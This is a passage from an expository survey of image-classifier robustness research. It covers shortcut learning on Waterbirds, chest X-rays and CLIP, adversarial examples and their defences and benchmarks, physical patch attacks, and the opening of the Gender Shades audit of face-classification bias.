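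Group DRO helps much less when the network can memorise the training set, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a strong penalty on large weights, which kept the network from fitting every picture. With this penalty, worst-group accuracy was 84.6% for group DRO and 21.3% for ordinary training. Small groups still did worse on new pictures than on training pictures, so the team added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5%, and a wider search for good settings raised it to 91.4%.

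In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) obtained similar results by discarding all but 56 pictures from each group, leaving 224. This gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%, compared with 87.1% for group DRO in their own runs. They also got 85.5% from ordinary training, whereas Sagawa and colleagues reported 63.7% after their search. Careful tuning can therefore account for much of a new method's apparent improvement.

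### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether a network that relies on the background has still learned to recognise birds. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the standard way. When they replaced the backgrounds in the test images with plain grey, its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. For a second network, trained only on images whose background matched the label, worst-group accuracy rose from 38.4% to 94.0%. Both networks could recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

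The weighting happens largely in the last layer, which adds up the evidence for each label. Suppose positive numbers favour "waterbird" and the network is given a photo of a landbird on a lake. If the bird contributes −2 and the lake +3, the total is +1 and the network wrongly labels the photo "waterbird". If the lake's contribution falls to +0.5, the total is −1.5 and the label is correctly "landbird". Real networks work in close to this way. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the scores for a Waterbirds image roughly equal the sum of the scores for the background alone and the bird alone.

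Their remedy replaces only the network's last layer, training a new one on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. This takes far less computation than retraining the whole network.

| Method | Background labels used to train | Worst group (%) | Average (%) | Results from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 63.7 | 97.0 | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Reweighting | Whole training set | 88.0 | 95.1 | Sagawa and colleagues |
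| Group DRO | Whole training set | 91.4 | 93.5 | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9 | 98.1 | Kirichenko and colleagues |
| New last layer | Validation set | 92.9 | 94.2 | Kirichenko and colleagues |

All the remedies lower average accuracy by a few points. A drop is expected because the average is calculated as if 95% of backgrounds match the object, which makes the background useful evidence.

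The networks had also been trained on ImageNet, which includes many birds, before they were trained on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues report similar results on other datasets where ImageNet gave no such advantage. But Le, Schlötterer and Seifert applied the method to medical images in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) and concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst-performing group while leaving the model susceptible to shortcuts.

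### What the remedies need to know in advance

Reweighting and group DRO need someone to label the background of every training picture. Retraining the last layer needs these labels only for a smaller set. *Just Train Twice* (2021) uses no background labels in training. It trains a first network briefly, assumes that the pictures this network misclassifies are mostly exceptions to the shortcut, and trains a second network on data in which those pictures are repeated many times. The second network's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 86.7%.

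Even this method needs group labels on the validation set, because researchers use worst-group accuracy there to choose the training settings and decide when to stop. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, which doesn't require group labels, the worst-group accuracy of the seven methods they compared fell by 10 to 24 points, averaged over two image datasets and two text datasets.

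The labels don't have to be perfect. In a dataset of celebrity faces where blond hair goes with being female, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the label for gender with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant ones. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the right label and 37.8% for ordinary training. But someone still had to suspect a cue related to gender. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which edits CLIP without any images, also requires a person to name the background as the problem first. A language model then rates 4,096 internal components of CLIP by how strongly they relate to background or location, and the method switches off those rated 3 or more out of 5. The makers of Waterbirds knew the shortcut because they had put it there, but a hospital that buys an X-ray classifier doesn't have that knowledge.

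### Pneumonia and the hospital's signature

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, examined 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai in New York and 3,807 from a network in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). The researchers trained convolutional networks on images from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and used the Indiana images only for testing. They kept all of each patient's images in either the training set or the test set.

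The measure was the AUC, the probability that the network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

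The network trained on X-rays from both hospitals, Mount Sinai and NIH, had an AUC of 0.931 on their combined test images but only 0.733 and 0.805 when each hospital's images were tested separately. When the images are combined, most comparisons are between a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it, and knowing the hospital is enough to get these right. A rule that ignored the X-ray and scored every patient by the hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUC of 0.861.

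A network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. But covering the token would not have solved the problem. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, perhaps because of differences in equipment or image compression.

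A network's ability to recognise the hospital doesn't prove that the pneumonia networks did so. For better evidence, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets of 10,000 patients from each of two hospitals, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varying only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. Strengthening the link between hospital and disease improved the network's results in internal tests and worsened them elsewhere. With equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% pneumonia at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

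The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays from there showed pneumonia. The network trained on data from both hospitals had the highest AUC in Indiana, so combining data was not harmful in itself. But its internal score of 0.931 greatly overstated how well it would do at a new hospital.

Training and using a network at one hospital doesn't rule out such shortcuts either. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, which the researchers noticed only after looking through the images by hand. Testing at another hospital could also miss some shortcuts. A network meant to detect collapsed lungs may learn to detect the chest tube that doctors insert as treatment,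 and then miss patients who have not yet had one.

Such drops still occur. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of chest X-rays from the same institution, the second of which covered a period almost a year longer. The AUC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second. It's impossible to tell from the drop alone whether the model had learned a shortcut, because the patients or the disease may also have changed. Finding the cause would require an experiment like the one with altered pneumonia rates.

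### Finding unknown shortcuts automatically

If nobody knows which groups to label, a program can search for them among a model's errors. Researchers call this slice discovery, where a slice is a group of images with something in common. *Domino* (2022) and similar methods run the model on labelled images it wasn't trained on and convert each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, often with CLIP. They then look for clusters of images with similar embeddings on which the model's error rate is unusually high. CLIP also converts text into embeddings that can be compared with those of images, so a program can describe a cluster by finding the phrase with the closest embedding, such as "a bird in a forest".

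To test whether a search finds a model's weak groups, researchers need models whose weak groups they already know. *Domino* counts a search as successful if, for each known group, one of the clusters has a precision above a set threshold. Precision is the share of a cluster's images that belong to the group, so it is 80% if 40 of the 50 images do.

However, a cluster only suggests where a model may be failing. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) treats a person's description of a cluster as a hypothesis and tests it by measuring whether the model does worse on images that fit the description. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) groups errors by which training images influenced them. This can identify the images that pushed the model towards a wrong answer, but the user still has to work out which feature of those images is responsible. The choice of embedding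 also limits which errors can be found. A feature that CLIP barely represents is unlikely to form a cluster, and *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) also uses CLIP for its main experiments.

The clearest figures on false alarms come from *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which used a language model instead of clustering to search for shortcuts. The team collected 11,225 multiple-choice image questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, then asked GPT-4o which errors came from a shortcut and what the misleading feature was. People reviewed its proposals, and for each remaining case an image generator made ten pictures with the feature and ten without it. In one case, an umbrella might lead a model to answer "rainy" although the sun is shining, so the test compares sunny scenes with and without umbrellas. Yang and colleagues kept a case if at least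 one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate on the pictures with the feature.

| Stage | Cases left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o blames a shortcut | 1,717 | 15% |
| People agree | 194 | 11% |
| Generated images confirm it | 124 | 64% |

People rejected almost nine in ten of GPT-4o's explanations, and tests with generated images failed to confirm a third of those that people accepted. The final check is fairly lenient, so some of the 124 confirmed shortcuts may be false alarms. If a feature had no effect and a model was right half the time, chance would still produce a 30-point drop in about 13% of cases, and at least one of three independent models would show such a drop in about a third of cases. The experiment can't show how many shortcuts the search missed, because people reviewed only the errors that GPT-4o selected.

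Another approach is to look inside the model. *From What to How* (2025) automatically flags components of CLIP that contribute more than expected to confident predictions, and people then inspect what those components respond to. This revealed over 220 failure cases, including some involving shortcuts, writing in the image and ambiguous names such as "crane". Researchers can also test a suspected background by disturbing it. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) added noise only to the background of loggerhead turtle photographs. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 97% to 23%, and CLIP's from 85% to 31%.

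### CLIP on animals in uncommon places

CLIP is much more robust than ImageNet-trained classifiers on most shifted test sets, but it still relies on backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested it on Waterbirds, where it recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% of those on land. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) tested whether it could tell spiders from crabs, and it correctly identified only about 42% of spiders on a beach, which is worse than chance.

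Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, looked for shortcuts specific to web-trained models. They collected photographs of animals from iNaturalist, labelled the backgrounds by hand and ran one CLIP model on them. For each of 45 animals whose accuracy varied by more than five points between backgrounds, they kept the easiest background and the hardest. Polar bears, for example, scored 97.6% on snow and 70.9% on grass. The resulting test, CounterAnimal, has 13,100 photographs. Accuracy in percent was:

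| Model | Training data | Common background | Uncommon background | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, used to choose the photographs | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's collection | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B (filtered) | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |
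| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust to these shortcuts than CLIP. Part of that difference must come from using a CLIP model to choose the photographs, the same filtering effect as in ImageNet-A. Still, every CLIP model lost at least nine points. Larger models and carefully filtered data reduced the drop, but adding more training images did not reliably help.

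*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that backgrounds alone can't explain these drops. This is plausible because the photographs are not composites like those in Waterbirds, so a vulture in a tree differs from one in the sky in pose as well as background.

CLIP's training gives it no special protection against relying on the background. CLIP learns to match pictures to captions, which rewards using any part of the picture that helps to predict the caption, including the snow around a polar bear. Wang and colleagues prove for a simplified model that CLIP learns to rely on the background if the background is linked strongly enough to the caption. They also fine-tuned CLIP on pictures in which each kind of object usually had one background colour. It was no more robust than an ordinary classifier, even when the captions mentioned the colour. A later analysis, *Concept Regions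 Matter* (2025), found that railway tracks still led CLIP to answer "locomotive" or "bullet train" when the photograph showed an unrelated object.

### Shortcuts in multimodal models

Yang and colleagues turned their 124 confirmed cases into a test called SpuriVerse and gave it to 15 multimodal models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The best scored 37.9% on the original photographs, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%. The test exaggerates the weakness, especially GPT-4o's, because it contains only questions GPT-4o had got wrong. But the other 14 models also did worse than chance, so they must share many of the same shortcuts. Backgrounds are only one type of shortcut, and more of the cases involved relying on the most prominent object in the scene or on things that usually occur together,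 such as ski poles and skiing.

Asking the models to reason step by step helped little. Warning them about misleading features and asking them to list these before answering raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 16.1% to 41.9%. Fine-tuning worked better. Yang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on generated pictures of some of the shortcuts and tested it on others it had not seen. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, which suggests that it had learned to examine the whole scene rather than just memorise a list of exceptions. However, its accuracy fell by about 14 points on ordinary questions, where the usual associations are often right.

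*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that multimodal models often confuse an object's colour with that of its background. When the researchers altered the surroundings, the models' answers suggested that they were inferring the colour from context.

### Scores and dates

On Waterbirds, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 63.7% in 2019. Group DRO reached 91.4% the same year, and retraining the last layer reached 92.9% in 2022. These papers give no human score, so it is unknown how much of the gap with human performance has been closed. The remedies all depended on labels for a shortcut that the researchers already knew about.

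The CLIP models tested on CounterAnimal in 2024 scored 9.4 to 30.2 points lower on uncommon backgrounds than on common ones. On SpuriVerse, the best unmodified model scored 37.9% in June 2025, and a fine-tuned one scored 78.4% on a held-out part of the test. Neither test has a published human score.

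## Small changes designed to deceive

A lake behind a landbird misleads a classifier by accident, but people can also mislead one deliberately, sometimes with changes too small for a viewer to notice. An input altered for this purpose is called an adversarial example. Attackers can adapt, so a defence that stops known attacks may fail against new ones. This has made progress hard to achieve and to measure.

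### The discovery of adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described the problem in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used a program to search for the smallest change to each picture's pixels that would make a network give a particular wrong answer. The search succeeded on every picture they tried. AlexNet labelled a series of photographs "ostrich" after changes that averaged about 0.65% of the range of pixel values.

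Random changes of this size have almost no effect. In a test on handwritten digits, the researchers added so much noise that people could hardly read the digits, yet about half of them still got the right label. Changes designed for a particular network, about a sixteenth as strong, reduced its accuracy to zero.

The designed changes also had some effect on other networks. Those computed for one small network made another misclassify 20.3% of the digits, whereas somewhat stronger random noise caused no errors. Many of the changes also worked on networks trained on entirely different pictures. The weakness therefore extends beyond one set of weights, and an attacker may not need access to the target model.

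### How tiny changes add up

Later researchers agreed on perturbation budgets, which limit how much an attacker may change a picture. A digital picture stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The usual budget for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, is 8/255, which means the attacker may raise or lower every colour value by up to eight steps. A value of 120 can therefore become anything from 112 to 128. The usual budget for ImageNet is 4/255.

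In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed that even a very simple classifier is vulnerable. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. An attacker can raise every value that has a positive weight and lower every value that has a negative one, so that all the effects push the score in the same direction:

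change in score = ε × m × n

Here ε is the budget, m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of input values. A larger picture has a larger n, so the same budget has a larger effect.

Suppose a linear classifier labels an image "cat" if its score is above zero and "dog" if it is below. Every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001, and colour values run from 0 to 1. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values and scores +2.0. If an attacker changes each value by 4/255, or about 0.0157, in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 0.0157 × 0.001 × 150,528, or about 2.4, and the label becomes "dog". If the attacker picked each direction at random, most of the effects would cancel out and the score would typically move by only 0.006.

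Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers build them from parts that behave almost linearly to make them easier to train. An attacker can therefore use the gradient of the loss as they would use the weights of a linear model. Backpropagation, which training uses to adjust the weights, can also calculate how a small change in each pixel would alter the loss. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

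A single step of this kind made one network misclassify 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Each pixel could change by up to a quarter of its full range, which is a lot, but people could still read the digits easily. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each, because a gradient is reliable only for small changes to the picture.

### Adversarial training and its costs

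The main defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples made during training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats attack and defence as two halves of one problem. If x is a picture, y its label, δ the attacker's change and f_θ the network with weights θ, training looks for

min_θ average over (x, y) of [ max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], where every |δ_i| ≤ ε

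The inner part finds the change within the budget that raises the loss L the most. The outer part finds the weights that minimize the average of this worst loss. If a photograph has a loss of 0.1 unaltered and 3.0 after the worst change, ordinary training hardly adjusts the weights for it, while adversarial training adjusts them to reduce the 3.0.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already shown that adversarial training works on digits. It reduced the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training with random noise of the same size left the rate at 86% or more.

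One drawback of adversarial training is the computation it requires. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the computation for a training step with the usual ten-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary step. Training with one-step attacks takes less computation but can fail badly. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a network trained this way with an attack budget of 8/255 that got 84.89% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures right and 0.00% under strong attack. At half that budget, the same method reached 61.58% under strong attack, so a developer may get no warning before it breaks down.

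Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with normally trained ones. The most robust ImageNet model scores 78.8% on unaltered photographs, 12.2 points below the best normal model. Part of that gap comes from other differences between the models, such as their design. Compared with normal models of the same design, robust models scored an average of 8.5 points lower on ImageNet and 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure is less certain because Bunzel often had to substitute a related design for the exact one. The loss has shrunk over time. Robust ImageNet models averaged 62.6% on unaltered photographs in 2019 and 77.4% in 2024.

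### Real but fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation that also accounts for the lost accuracy. It argues that photographs contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label well but are easily destroyed or reversed by a tiny change. People don't notice these patterns. A network trained only to be accurate uses them because they help it predict the label, and one that has to withstand attacks must give up some of this useful information.

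Their best evidence comes from deliberately mislabelled pictures. They altered each picture until a network gave it a chosen wrong label, then recorded that label as the right one. To a person, the collection is full of errors, such as dogs labelled "cat". A new network trained on it still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures, so it must have learned something real about cats from the invisible changes. In the reverse experiment, they stripped pictures of their fragile features, and a network trained on them in the ordinary way had some resistance to attack.

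Three later papers narrow the theory. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many fragile features are small parts of meaningful ones, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that a useful feature should also help networks that learn without labels, and that fragile features help those networks little. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples exploit faults in one particular set of weights instead of fragile features. The mislabelled pictures show that fragile features exist, but not that they explain every successful attack.

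Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) approach the question through geometry in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so it is a point in 3,072-dimensional space. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network classified it as, say, a cat with more than 90% confidence. They repeated this many times and measured how many dimensions the resulting images varied in. For a normal network, the images varied in about 3,060 dimensions, while real photographs of one category vary in only 10 to 20. The images that the network confidently classifies as cats fill nearly the whole space, so any photograph of a dog lies close to one of them.

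Across 18 networks, those with fewer such dimensions were more robust, as the explanation predicts. This is a correlation, and adversarial training might cause both the robustness and the drop in dimensions. Even the most robust networks were far from the number of dimensions measured for real photographs. CLIP has the same problem. The images it matched to a string of random letters varied in about as many dimensions as those it matched to "a photo of a bedroom".

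### Why many defences failed, and how testing improved

Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that a network classifies correctly no matter which allowed change an attacker makes. Testers can't try every change, so they run an attack and measure the share of pictures that the network still classifies correctly. That share is only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack might cause more errors.

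For years, developers often tested their own defences with attacks that were too weak. Some defences only made the gradient useless, so attacks that relied on it failed even though harmful changes still existed. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a standard test that needs no tuning. Two of the attacks follow the gradient and set their own step sizes, a third looks for the smallest harmful change, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) points out that Square Attack makes it unlikely that a defence will score well just by hiding its gradients.

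Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models and found that the published figures were often more than ten points too high, according to *Auto-ART* (2026). Scores still depend on the test used. For example, one network in *Catastrophic Overfitting* scored 51.31% under a 50-step gradient attack and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their AutoAttack scores. *Initial Query*, a page on security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, reproduces its CIFAR-10 table from early 2024. Some defences from 2019 and 2020 are near the bottom, with robust accuracies of 1.35%, 0.28% and 0.00%, hardly better than no defence. The table also shows that AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. A network from 2021 scored 71.28% on it, which would have stood as the record for two years, but its score fell to 64.20% when testers added adversarial examples made for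 a different network.

### The best scores since 2018

The table gives the highest robust accuracy, in percent, among each year's RobustBench entries. The 2018 model predates AutoAttack, so its score comes from later testing.

| Year | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | ImageNet, budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0 | no entry |
| 2019 | 59.5 | 29.2 |
| 2020 | 65.9 | 38.1 |
| 2021 | 66.6 | no entry |
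| 2022 | 65.8 | 47.6 |
| 2023 | 71.1 | 59.6 |
| 2024 | 75.3 | 62.1 |
| 2025 to July 2026 | no entry | no entry |

On CIFAR-10, 22 of the 31 points gained since 2018 came in the first two years. Much of the later progress came from training pictures made by image generators. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of these pictures in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Under a 40-step gradient attack, their network scored 56.9% when trained only on CIFAR-10's own pictures and 73.8% when nine tenths of its training pictures were artificial. Their largest model reached 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% on unaltered pictures.

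The current records come from a small change to trained networks. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) reasoned that tiny variations around a feature's average carry little information but can be exploited by an attacker. Their method, *MeanSparse*, replaces any value close to the average with the average itself. If the average is 0.50 and the threshold is 0.04, a value of 0.53 becomes 0.50, while a value of 0.60 stays the same. This raised the best CIFAR-10 score from 73.71% to 75.28% and the best ImageNet score from 59.56% to 62.12%, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. The replacement also makes the gradient zero near the average, so part of the gain may come from making the attack harder to run.

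Bunzel found in July 2026 that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024. Progress may have stalled, or researchers may have stopped submitting models. In November 2026, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues) listed a network at 62.3% on ImageNet. This is not a new record, because the 62.3% comes from a sample of 1,000 photographs, while *EasyRobust* (2025) describes the RobustBench test as using 5,000. The network appears to be the one that scored 59.56% on RobustBench before Amini and colleagues modified it, so the choice of photographs alone can shift a score by almost three points.

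### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more data would eventually solve the CIFAR-10 problem. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million artificial pictures of varying quality, then fitted formulas to the results. For pictures of perfect quality, one of these is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow. E does not, and it corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. The formulas also helped them choose better training settings, which produced the 73.71% record that MeanSparse later raised. But reaching the human level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. The record model had needed a little over 10^21.

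To estimate human accuracy, three members of the team classified the 2,629 altered pictures that their best network had misclassified. They got about 64% right. If people also got the other 7,371 right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

People lost accuracy because some of the pictures no longer matched their labels. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures "invalid". In 39% of these, the change had turned the picture into a recognisable image of something else, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Others had become too unclear to name. Without the invalid pictures, the network scored 79.49% and people an estimated 96.46%.

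Both estimates are rough. The human estimate comes from three people who knew the project, and it assumes they would make no errors on the easier pictures. It also uses changes designed to fool a network, and changes designed to fool people might lower their score further. The formula extends the trend to hundreds of millions of times more computation than anyone had used. The invalid pictures are stronger evidence that a perfect score is out of reach, since no viewer can reliably give a label that no longer fits.

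### What certified guarantees reach

Certified robustness replaces testing by attack with a mathematical proof that no change to the image within a set size limit can alter the network's answer. One way to get such a proof is to limit how much the network's scores can change for a given change in the image. If the right answer's score leads by 0.5, and that lead can shrink by at most 2 per unit of change in the image, no change smaller than 0.25 can overturn the answer.

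Such guarantees hold against future attacks but cover far fewer pictures. On the early-2024 leaderboard, a verified network from 2020 has a provable accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about half the accuracy under attack of the best adversarially trained network from the same year. AutoAttack reduced the verified network's accuracy to 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. The network classified only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly.

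Many certified networks therefore aim at a smaller budget. *LipShiFT* (2025) builds a limit of this kind into a vision transformer and compares it with rival networks at 36/255. This budget limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes across the whole image. An attacker who altered all 3,072 colour values equally could move each by only about 0.65 of a step, compared with eight steps under the usual budget of 8/255.

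### Robust networks and human judgement

A network that withstands small changes doesn't necessarily sort pictures as people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this with images on which two robust networks disagree. A program adjusted an image generator's input until one network was confident that the image showed, for example, a lion and the other was confident that it showed a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for some of the 1,008 images.

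Each of the four networks agreed with people about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%) on images designed to make it disagree with another network. The average had to be close to 50%, because whenever one network in a pair agreed with a person, the other disagreed. The result therefore shows only that none of the four was much closer to people than the others. A more informative result is that 17 other robust networks, which were not used to make the images, agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

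### Patches, stripes and written labels

An attacker in the street can't adjust every pixel a camera records, but can put something visible in front of it. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) tested patterned patches meant for printing on clothing. Each of 11 models had to find a person in a photograph and draw a box around them. The team had full access to each model and designed a separate patch for it. They counted only photographs in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey square, so any failure came from the pattern and not from the covered area.

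On 999 street photographs from the self-driving company Waymo, the patches defeated the six conventional detectors in 25.3% to 86.1% of cases and the five small multimodal models in 5.8% to 39.7%. On the more varied photographs used during development, the ranges were 18.2% to 78.3% for the detectors and 9.2% to 57.7% for the multimodal models, so replacing a detector with a multimodal model doesn't guarantee better protection. Conventional detectors mostly detected no one, whereas one multimodal model, Qwen3-VL-2B, nearly always drew a box in the wrong place, which a vehicle's planning software could treat as a valid result. The team added the patches to the photographs digitally, so the figures don't show how well printed patches would work when the light changes or the cloth folds.

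A second physical weakness affects how machines estimate distance. Vehicles and robots with two cameras do this by matching points between the two views, and a repeated pattern creates several plausible matches. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. The perception system underestimated the distance to part of the car by enough to trigger automatic braking. Striped fences can have a similar effect without an attacker. The researchers found the weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. Their remedy changes how the software handles repeated patterns and does not depend on more training examples.

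The simplest attack is to write a misleading word on an object, which takes only a pen. Liang and colleagues note earlier work showing that CLIP-style encoders can classify an object by the words written on it. In the best-known demonstration, from 2021, CLIP classified an apple as an iPod because it had a paper label with the word "iPod" on it. Words in a web image often appear in its caption too, so CLIP's training rewards reading them, and writing becomes another shortcut. Liang and colleagues' program also came to produce patches with shapes resembling text when it attacked multimodal models, while its patches against conventional detectors consisted of fine patterns.

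### Scores and dates

On CIFAR-10, when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its full range, the best model's accuracy rose from 44.04% in 2018 to 75.28% in 2024, which was still the record in July 2026. That gain closed 67% of the gap between the 2018 result and human accuracy, which was estimated in 2024 at 90.46%. A normally trained network scores 0.0% on the same test.

On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, the best score rose from 29.2% in 2019 to 62.12% in 2024, and no higher entry had appeared by July 2026. There is no human score for this test. The highest provable accuracy on the early-2024 CIFAR-10 leaderboard is 32.24%, from 2020. The first comparable scores for patches date from October 2026, when the failure rate on driving photographs ranged from 5.8% to 86.1%. There is no human baseline for patches either.

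## Unequal errors across faces and countries

Average accuracy can hide errors on some groups of people, just as it can hide errors on birds with unusual backgrounds. Measuring worst-group accuracy on faces requires photographs of enough people in every group, which the standard collections of the mid-2010s lacked.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial systems, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that labelled a face as male or female. It also examined two existing test collections, in which 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of one of the collections.

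They therefore built a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament and populations near opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. In the new set, 46.4% of the people had darker skin. Error rates in percent were:

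| System | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Random guessing would give an error rate of 50%. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the set but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors, depending on the system.

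Differences between the countries' photographs clearly can't explain most of the gap. The European portraits tended to be sharper and to vary less in pose, so Buolamwini and Gebru separately checked the results for the 437 South African portraits, which had good resolution and the most consistent lighting. The systems still got 23.8% to 36.0% of the darker-skinned women wrong, and no more than 5.7% of any other group. The figures for lighter-skinned people are rough, because only 91 of these South Africans had lighter skin. Skin colour itself may not be the cause either. The researchers suggest that darker skin may go together with face shapes, or with ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rare in the training data.

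### What happened to the firms named in the audit

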